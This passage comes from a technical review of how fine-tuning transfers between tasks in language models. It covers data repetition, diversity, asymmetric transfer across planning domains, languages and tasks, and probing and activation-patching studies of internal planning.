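| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |

The last two runs each used about 20,000 training examples, counting repeats. Training on 2,500 examples eight times worked better than training on 20,000 once, and the advantage carried over to other subjects. In programming, the score rose from the base model's 37.5% by 14 points with repetition and by 8 without it. The gap on AIME is less certain because that test is so small, but repetition also did better on the larger tests.

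The larger dataset worked better when the model also saw it eight times. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that variety still helps. That may be right, but this run also used eight times as many examples per step, and so showed the model about 160,000 examples, counting repeats. Repeating the 2,500 examples 64 times at 256 per step would have isolated the effect of variety.

The training schedule can therefore determine whether the smaller of two datasets transfers less. It could also reverse an asymmetry between two domains. In the agent experiments, Sokoban training harmed SciWorld performance less than ALFWorld training did after 150 steps, but about as much once the Sokoban training had continued for 300.

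In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested repetition over a much wider range. They trained three base models on long reasoning traces covering maths, programming, instruction following and conversation. Each step used one example, so runs with the same number of steps showed the model the same number of examples, counting repeats. These are average scores on two years of AIME problems and GPQA after 51,200 steps.

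| Distinct examples | Passes | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo scored more than twice as high when trained on 400 examples repeated 128 times as when trained on 51,200 examples once. The researchers chose each model's learning rate using the single-pass run, which, if anything, favoured the larger dataset.

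Part of the explanation is that the models had to learn to finish their answers. Olmo finished only 24% of its answers after one pass and about 89% after 32. If the 24% applies to the largest dataset, roughly seven in ten finished answers were correct after one pass, compared with about four in ten after 32. Its reasoning may not have got worse, because the problems it finished after one pass were probably mostly the easier ones. Much of the higher score must have come from finishing more answers.

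A shared format could produce one-way transfer if only one of two datasets gets enough repetition to teach a model to finish its answers. Training on that dataset will help on every test that requires a long answer, while training on the other will seem not to transfer. Reporting the share of finished answers for every cell of the matrix would reveal the problem.

The best schedule also differed between models. Qwen3-4B did best with eight passes and scored less than half as much with 128. A fixed number of steps may therefore suit one dataset better than the other, which could make the comparison unfair.

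Kopiczko and colleagues found that gains levelled off once a model could predict nearly every token of its training examples. Stopping both models at that point might make the comparison fairer, though they would then have trained for different numbers of steps. It is safest to report results for several training schedules on each dataset.

More data did not always help either. When the teacher was Qwen3-8B, quadrupling the number of steps and allowing larger datasets raised Olmo's best average from 26.1% to 35.5%. With the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B as the teacher, it fell from 21.6% to 20.8%. So a larger training set may not help if its solutions are poor.

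These experiments show that an uncontrolled schedule can create differences larger than most of the cross-domain gains in formal planning or agent work. They don't compare transfer between two separate domains, however, because the main training data covered several subjects.

### What kind of variety matters?

Li, Chen and Varakantham (2024), in *Unlocking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning*, tested the effect of variety while holding the number of problems fixed. They started with 5,000 block problems and chose subsets of 100 to 1,000.

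To measure how different two problems were, they turned each into a graph, with blocks as points and relations such as "on top of" as links. They grouped similar graphs into as many clusters as they wanted training problems, then selected the problem nearest the centre of each cluster. For comparison, they chose other subsets at random or by applying the same method to the problems' wording. These are the results for GPT-3.5.

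| Problems in training | Random choice | Varied wording | Varied structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8% | 60.4% | 71.7% |
| 200 | 72.4% | 73.2% | 77.6% |
| 400 | 81.9% | 82.8% | 85.8% |
| 1,000 | 91.9% | 92.5% | 94.9% |

Varied structure added 10 points with 100 problems, about as much as doubling the size of a random sample. The advantage shrank to 3 points with 1,000 problems, probably because a large random sample already covers most kinds of problem.

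Varying the wording made little difference. Swapping two blocks changes a problem's solution but barely changes its description, so the two problems score as nearly identical on a measure based on wording. Conversely, a thousand delivery problems with different street names could all have the same plan. In a size-matched transfer experiment, researchers should therefore match the problems' structure as well as their vocabulary.

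The method also picks the problem nearest the centre of each cluster, which favours typical problems, so variety may not explain the whole gain. Tong and colleagues' newer route-finding experiments support the view that variety helps, because training on many different pairs of points worked better than training on many routes between fewer pairs. But the block experiments used block problems for both training and testing, and the route-finding tests kept the same actions as training. Whether variety within one domain helps in another is still largely untested in formal planning.

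### One-way transfer between datasets of equal size

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 1,000 problems with a fixed number of blocks and tested them on problems with other numbers.

| Model and training | Four-block problems | Six-block problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, before training | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-3.5, four blocks | 91.9% | 34.0% |
| GPT-3.5, six blocks | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, before training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
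| Llama-3-8B, four blocks | 91.3% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, six blocks | 65.6% | 58.6% |

Transfer was much stronger from six blocks to four than from four to six. Four-block problems are easier, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, which remains when each gain is measured as a share of the gain from training on the tested size. For GPT-3.5, that share was 81% from six blocks to four and 48% from four to six. For Llama, the shares were 72% and 26%.

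The number of training problems can't explain why transfer runs mainly one way, since both datasets had 1,000. An obvious explanation is that six-block plans require the skills needed for four blocks and also give practice at longer plans. Tong's route-finding models likewise had trouble with routes longer than those in training.

Datasets of equal size can differ in variety. Ignoring colours, three distinct blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, four in 73 and six in 4,051. Pairing every start with every goal gives at most 169 three-block problems, about 5,300 four-block problems and more than 16 million six-block problems. A sample of 1,000 problems therefore contains nearly a fifth of all possible four-block problems but only a tiny fraction of the six-block ones. A model trained on four blocks may see so many near-repeats that it learns less about new arrangements. Longer plans also give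 the six-block model more text to learn from.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by fine-tuning a model on 1,000 six-block problems that all resemble one another. If the model still did well on four-block problems, plan length would be a more likely cause than variety. Adding a few long plans to the four-block data would then test whether length also helps transfer to six-block problems.

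In the same study, an apparent asymmetry disappears when the base model is included. GPT-3.5 solved 3.1% of block problems after training on Logistics, the package-delivery domain, but only 0.3% of Logistics problems after training on blocks. The Logistics training set was also twice as large (400 problems against 200). But before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 had solved between 0.4% and 8.0% of block problems, depending on the number of blocks, and 0.7% of Logistics problems, so there is no convincing evidence of transfer in either direction.

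### The same questions in eleven languages

Translation lets researchers match two datasets much more closely. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on four question-answering tasks, each in 11 languages. For each task, the training sets contained the same questions in different languages, so they had the same size and nearly the same variety. Each experiment used three seeds.

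Transfer was still stronger in one direction than the other. Training in Portuguese raised Spanish scores by 2.99 points, compared with 1.50 in the reverse direction. Training in Bengali raised Italian scores by 1.08 points, compared with only 0.28 in the reverse direction.

The test language accounted for 75% of the variation in these gains and the training language for 9%. Spanish gained the most on average and Bengali the least, whichever language was used for training. Pre-training may explain this, since the data probably included far more Spanish than Bengali. Gains also tended to be larger between languages with similar grammar, and the quality of the machine translations may have varied.

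The gains were small, and most of them came from one task, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The same broad division between strong and weak target languages appeared across models, but beyond that, the languages that gained most from a given source were almost completely different in each model. The experiment shows that matched datasets can transfer unequally, but the result for any particular pair of languages could differ in another model.

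### Targets that gain from almost any training

Dymkiewicz and colleagues also measured transfer between tasks in the same language. Three tasks had 300 examples each, and Global-MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had 215. These are the average changes in points.

| Training task | Change on Global-MMLU | Change on HellaSwag (common sense) | Change on ARC-Challenge (science) | Change on TruthfulQA |
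|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +3.09 | +0.24 | – | −0.01 |
| HellaSwag | +2.55 | – | +0.36 | −0.15 |
| TruthfulQA | +2.71 | +1.24 | −0.43 | – |
| Global-MMLU | – | +0.09 | +0.14 | −0.14 |

Global-MMLU improved by a similar amount after training on any of the other three tasks, so its gain after training on ARC-Challenge had little to do with science. Across all the task pairs, the target accounted for 49% of the variation and the source for 2%. The one-way transfer from ARC-Challenge to Global-MMLU is therefore weak evidence that science questions teach a general skill and Global-MMLU questions do not.

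Global-MMLU also seems to have been a poor training set, which would leave little to transfer to other tasks. Training on it in one language raised Global-MMLU scores in other languages by only 0.69 points, much less than training on a different task in the same language did. It had somewhat fewer examples, which may have contributed.

A shared answer format could explain some of the Global-MMLU gain, since fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag also trains the model to answer with a letter. But fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, which trained the model to write a full answer, helped nearly as much. Training on an unrelated task with no multiple-choice questions would show whether almost any fine-tuning raises Global-MMLU scores.

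With only two domains, researchers can't tell whether transfer runs mainly one way because the source is broadly useful or because the target improves easily. A third domain lets them compare different sources on the same target. In the agent experiments of Xi and colleagues, BabyAI was a target that improved easily, as its score rose after training in any of four other environments.

With more domains, researchers could also test whether some targets gain easily because pre-training covered them well. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 automatically checkable RL problems in maths, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. Maths and programming are probably much more common in pre-training data than simulation puzzles. If coverage matters, scores in maths and programming should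 rise after training in almost any domain, while simulation scores should rise mainly after training on simulation.

Cheng and colleagues report that several factors affected transfer between domains and that training on a mix of all six worked well. Their two models, trained by RL on that mix, beat leading open RL models by 7.3% and 7.8% across 17 tasks. Those comparisons can't isolate the effect of pre-training coverage, because the competing models had different training data. A stronger test would use a base model with public pre-training data, such as Olmo, and count how often each kind of problem appears in that data.

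### Ceilings and biases in belief revision

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* shows how several of these problems can occur together. It tests belief revision in four domains. In the Priority domain, a model chooses the candidate who has priority. The researchers then withdraw the priority, and the model must choose the candidate with the highest score, who may or may not be the same one. The other three domains use logic problems (FOLIO and ProofWriter) and questions about where people are (bAbI).

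*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* used 1,000 training examples for Priority and 500 for each of the others. The researchers made the 500 FOLIO examples from only 82 original problems by changing names, reordering premises and negating conclusions. Priority had about three times as many separate cases as FOLIO.

These are the average changes for five models after training on Priority.

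| Target | When the answer should stay the same | When it should change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | +6.0 | −3.6 | +1.2 |
| ProofWriter | +2.0 | +2.6 | +2.3 |
| bAbI | +5.8 | +5.1 | +5.5 |

The 6-point gain on FOLIO came with a loss, so it may not reflect transfer. The models may simply have become more likely to keep their first answer. Gemma3-4B shows this pattern most clearly, gaining 23.4 points when the answer should stay the same and losing 12.4 when it should change. The improvement on bAbI is more convincing evidence of transfer because both scores rose.

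Transfer into Priority is limited for a different reason. When the answer should change, three of the five models already scored at least 99.9% on Priority before training, so training on another dataset could hardly raise their scores. When the answer should stay the same, Qwen3-14B scored only 17.1% and had plenty of room to improve. The direction of transfer could therefore depend on which half of the test is used to measure it. A fair comparison would average the two halves, leave out models that started near 100%, and reduce the Priority set to the same number of separate cases as the target set.

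### Could the tasks themselves be responsible?

If an asymmetry remains after all these controls, the strategies for one task may include those for the other. Researchers can look for this without fine-tuning by extracting strategies as text and giving them to a model. *METRO* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for conversations in which the two sides want different things, such as haggling over a price or persuading someone to give to charity.

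The method uses a language model to label each move in a transcript, such as giving information about the charity or making an emotional appeal. It groups similar points from different conversations and records which sequences of moves led from those points to success. During a new conversation, the system finds the most similar group and gives that group's best moves to the model as advice.

Yang and colleagues report that strategies taken from other domains remained highly effective. Because they don't train the model, differences in training steps or learned formats can't affect the direction of transfer. If advice from charity appeals helped with haggling but haggling advice didn't help with charity appeals, differences between the tasks would be a more plausible cause. Building trust could help in both, while an offer to split the difference on price might have no use in a charity appeal.

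Dataset size would still matter. Their system uses the lower end of the Wilson interval, which gives less weight to sequences that appear only a few times, even successful ones. A larger collection of transcripts would therefore provide more strategies with enough evidence to be weighted heavily. To attribute an asymmetry to the tasks, researchers would have to match the number and quality of the transcripts, then remove the strategies that both tasks share and check whether the transfer disappears.

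### What an uncontrolled asymmetry supports

The invented table alone shows that three passes through 10,000 varied delivery problems improved this model's block planning by about 12 points, and that three passes through 1,000 similar block problems hardly changed its delivery planning. If the error bar for the difference excludes zero, the table also supports the claim that these two training runs transferred unequally. That may be enough for someone choosing between the datasets as they are.

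The experiment compared only one dataset of each kind of task, so the table doesn't support the claim that delivery planning is more general or that block planning fails to transfer. Matching the datasets' size and variety and the training schedule would make those claims more plausible, but scores on the block test might still improve after almost any training. The case for a general delivery strategy would be much stronger if matched delivery training also beat block training on several other tasks, such as moving containers or scheduling machines.

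## Can the strategy be seen in the model's behaviour or internal states?

So far, the strategy can be seen only in part. By changing a model's internal activations, researchers have found that some models prepare for a word before writing it, usually only a few words ahead. The few comparisons with base models suggest that fine-tuning refines this ability more than it creates it. None of the studies found so far tracks a planning strategy from one domain to another.

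Accuracy doesn't show which strategy a model uses, because different procedures can produce the same score. Valmeekam and colleagues' small models did about equally well on Wilson mazes whether or not they followed a valid search, and the difference was visible only in their written traces. Researchers can also look at activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token.

### Counting behaviours

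Researchers who study reasoning traces often count a few behaviours that should help with planning. A program can look for phrases typical of each behaviour, but a model can write the phrase without doing what it describes.

| Behaviour | Example in a delivery problem | Phrase a program might count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | Giving up a route that turns out to be blocked | "Wait" | The model carries on along the same route |
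| Checking | Confirming that the parcel is in the van | "Let me check" | The model repeats its claim without consulting the facts |
| Subgoal setting | Deciding to get the van to the station first | "First, I need to" | Every training example began this way |
| Change of approach | Switching from planning forwards to working back from the school | "Alternatively" | The new method is the old one reworded |

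Ren and colleagues' smallest model, which announced the same check dozens of times, is an extreme case.

Counts of words such as "wait" are also hard to compare between models. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) counted exact matches of the token "Wait" in answers to grade-school maths problems. They found 55 in 1,287 answers from Qwen3-4B, three in all the answers from Qwen3-32B, and none in 1,313 from Llama-3.1-8B. They explain that models retract after errors, and that the other two models rarely made errors on these problems. If "wait" becomes rarer after fine-tuning, the model may therefore be making fewer errors.

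A second language model can judge whether a behaviour occurred, but researchers need to check its judgements. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, asked Claude whether a text was coherent and whether its wording had changed to prepare for a particular later word. Claude agreed with human labels on coherence in 80 of 100 examples, and most of its errors were accepting incoherent texts. Studies of planning need to detect preparation for later steps, but Claude's answers about preparation were too unreliable to use, so the researchers labelled those examples by hand.

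### Testing whether a behaviour does any work

Planting errors in a plan is a better test than counting phrases. Researchers could give a model the start of a delivery plan in which the van leaves the station without the parcel, and a matching start with no mistake. A model that reconsiders after 80% of the flawed starts and 10% of the sound ones is responding to errors, while one that reconsiders after 80% of both is only reconsidering out of habit.

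Next, researchers can remove the behaviour and see whether accuracy falls. When the model begins to backtrack, they replace that passage with a continuation of its original approach, then let the model finish. Deleting only the word "wait" isn't enough, because the model can backtrack without it. Any edit may disturb the text, so as a control they should also replace equally long passages that contain no backtracking.

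A behaviour can also be real but explain little of a gain. The extra testing in Surge AI's office-to-software study may be an example.

### Five reasoning skills

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, measured skills with separate problems instead of counting phrases. Their benchmark tests calculation, enumeration (listing every case), simulation (following a process step by step), fact retrieval and diagnosis. For diagnosis, the researchers planted an error in a valid solution, such as a contradiction or a dropped condition, and the model had to find and correct it.

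They tested the SFT and RL versions of Qwen3-14B from Huan and colleagues' experiment and smaller models trained the same way, all on maths. RL gave a fairly even profile across the five skills, while SFT raised some and lowered others. In maths, the 4-billion-parameter SFT model scored about three times as high as its base model on diagnosis but lower on enumeration and simulation. The 14-billion-parameter SFT model scored lower than its base model on calculation, simulation and especially fact retrieval.

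SFT on short solutions mostly favoured calculation, while SFT on long reasoning gave a more even profile. The same was true in physics, a subject absent from training. On non-reasoning tasks, SFT and RL both transferred weakly, though RL again had the more even profile.

Bai and colleagues conclude that SFT overfits to surface patterns. The diagnosis score may itself reward one such pattern, because it requires an explicit self-check as well as a correct answer, and training on traces full of "wait, let's recheck" teaches the required wording. Scoring only the correction would show how much of the SFT model's gain came from finding errors. The five skills also don't include choosing which step to take next, although they do include simulation, which a planner needs.

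SFT and RL produced different behaviour but similar feature profiles inside the models. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many "features", each ideally active for one concept. At the middle layer of the 4-billion-parameter models, both kinds of training increased the share of features linked to fact retrieval and diagnosis, while the shares for calculation and simulation hardly changed. The share of features linked to a skill is therefore not a measure of how well the model uses it.

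Bai and colleagues also report that SFT and RL changed about 98% of the 14-billion-parameter model's parameters by nearly the same total amount, and they attribute the differences in behaviour to the training objective. The similar totals are surprising because their recipe gives RL a learning rate 50 times lower than SFT for a similar number of steps, so RL should have changed the parameters much less.

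### Reading activations with a probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. To find out whether a model keeps track of the van, researchers collect its activations h partway through many plans and label each one by whether the van is at the station. The probe then learns weights w and a constant b for

p(van at station) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

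If a linear probe predicts well on new plans, the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract. As a control, researchers train the same probe on shuffled labels.

*Why2Speak* (2026) shows that a probe's results can depend on when it is applied. Activations at the end of the reasoning matched the model's stated reason better than they matched the correct one. The match with the stated reason was mostly absent before the reasoning began. A probe applied after a model has written "go to the station first" may therefore only be detecting that sentence.

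*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* applied probes to Gemma models fine-tuned on block stacking or parcel logistics. By the middle layers, the probes separated legal next actions from illegal ones almost perfectly. They also detected whether the robot arm was empty, but did poorly at identifying which block was on top of which.

The researchers then tested models trained on problems with three to five blocks on problems with six to ten. The probes still identified legal actions well, even in a model that had been trained on random legal moves and now reached none of the goals. Between 51% and 72% of that model's plans contained no illegal action. Belcamino's model likewise made mostly legal moves in new domains without reaching the goals. A model can evidently represent which moves are legal without being able to choose the ones that reach the goal.

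### Why knowing the length isn't having a plan

Merzouk and colleagues trained probes to predict how many tokens remained in a response, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and up to seven datasets. Two datasets were synthetic, with prompts to count up to a number or down from it, and the other five contained ordinary questions and problems. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probes' error on the ordinary datasets was 57% to 88% of the error from always guessing the median.

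The researchers then tested each probe on other datasets. They counted a probe as transferring if it predicted better than always guessing the target dataset's median.

| Probe trained on | Transferred to another dataset | Transferred between ordinary and synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | 29 of 44 cases | 10 of 18 cases |
| Synthetic counting | 2 of 28 cases | 0 of 22 cases |

This one-way transfer occurs in a probe, and the language model itself is unchanged. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on counting can rely on anything related to the one number in the prompt, while a probe trained on ordinary questions has to find a signal that works for many kinds of response. Dataset size probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The counting datasets had 301 training examples each, and most of the others had thousands. But one ordinary dataset had only 800,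 and the Llama probe trained on it transferred to three of four targets.

Length is still a poor proxy for a plan. Two delivery plans can be the same length even if only one delivers the parcel, and a model might predict a long answer to a hard-looking problem without having a way to solve it. On grade-school maths, a simple regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary improved on the constant guess by about half as much as the probe did.

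The probe's estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at "Wait" but fell by about 1 at matched positions. That might mean the model had found more work to do, or only that the probe had learned to associate "Wait" with long passages. Adding the probe's direction to the activations at one layer changed the average response length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283. The researchers did not test a random direction or measure accuracy. They avoid the word "plan" because nothing shows that the model normally uses the estimate.

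### Changing the activations

An intervention tests whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers can set a feature to zero, strengthen it, or replace an activation with one from another prompt (patching). If the output changes as predicted, the activation affects what the model writes.

Hanna and Ameisen give an example of information that a probe can detect but that has little effect on the model's output. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe predicted the animal fairly well from Llama-3-8B's activations at the end of the prompt. But when they replaced all the activations at that position with those from another prompt, the models switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time.

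They therefore set two conditions for planning. A model's representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, and must also cause it to write earlier words that prepare for that word. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, must choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Qwen3-14B did this reliably. Setting its accountant-related features to zero made "an" less likely, and strengthening such features where a model had failed made "an" more likely.

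Planning further ahead was much weaker. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line, the larger models adopted the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words leading up to it also changed, but not in ways that made the new rhyme easier to reach. The equivalent in a delivery problem would be changing the destination to the hospital without changing the route.

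Results also differ between models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested. They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B adopted the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, though the interval is wide (48% to 78%) because there were only five pairs of prompts. Patching the line break had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which instead relied on the last word of the first line.

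A failed probe isn't decisive either. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), probes gave no stable signal about distant tokens in a small model trained on an artificial grammar, and the paper relies on a different statistical measure.

### Does fine-tuning change what the model prepares?

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison, testing base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on short programming tasks. It counted a feature as planning if the feature represented a later token and if suppressing it changed the next token, changed the text in between and removed the later token.

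One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The tuned model's code for this needed a "1" near the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed features for "1" much earlier in the line, the model closed the bracket too soon and the code failed.

Nainani and colleagues could classify the tuned model's method in 24 of the 60 tasks it had solved. It planned in 13 and improvised in the other 11, where it did not prepare for a later token. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only seven of the 13 planned ones. It often planned too, but sometimes for the wrong token. On one task, it prepared for both a correct formula and an incorrect one, and suppressing the incorrect one led it to the right answer. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. The evidence fits that conclusion, but the sample is small. It also includes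 only tasks the tuned model could solve, so it could not reveal cases where tuning made planning worse.

Hanna and Ameisen found no consistent benefit from tuning. Base Qwen3 models were slightly better at choosing "a" or "an", while the tuned versions were much better at choosing "is" or "are" before a number they had to work out. These comparisons measured accuracy, so they don't show whether tuning changed the internal mechanism.

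*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to formal planning. QwQ-32B, a model trained to write long reasoning, solved 96% of 300 block problems with ordinary names but only 35% in one version with misleading names. As it reasoned, its activations for each renamed action became more similar to its activations for the same action under other names. Averaging these activations across names and inserting the result early in the reasoning improved accuracy, by up to 10% in some versions. Random changes to the early layers also helped, perhaps by weakening the words' usual meanings. In later layers, the averaged activations worked better than random changes.

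The base model's activations adapted in nearly the same way when it read QwQ's reasoning, although it solved none of the renamed problems by itself. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the ability to adapt, and that QwQ's advantage was writing enough reasoning to use it. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) cites several earlier studies that also found that fine-tuning reuses the base model's representations, though its own results suggest that fine-tuning changes how a model moves between internal states.

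Learning that "attack" means "pick up" is different from knowing when to pick something up, and every problem in that experiment was about blocks. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tested probes on planning tasks left out of their training, and the probes beat the simpler baselines. But they predicted how difficult a problem would be, not which steps would solve it. None of the studies found so far trains a model on one kind of planning problem and compares how the model represents a later step in the source and target domains.

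Existing methods would need adapting for that comparison. Nainani and colleagues exclude any later token that already appears in the prompt, because the model might just be attending to it there. In PDDL, the prompt lists nearly every action and object the plan will use, so this rule would exclude nearly all of them. Researchers could instead use pairs of delivery problems with the same names but different correct routes, then patch activations from one into the other before the model writes its first action. If the whole route changed to suit the problem the activations came from, the model had probably prepared it in advance. If nothing changed, the model could still have a sound strategy that it carries out one step at a time as it writes.
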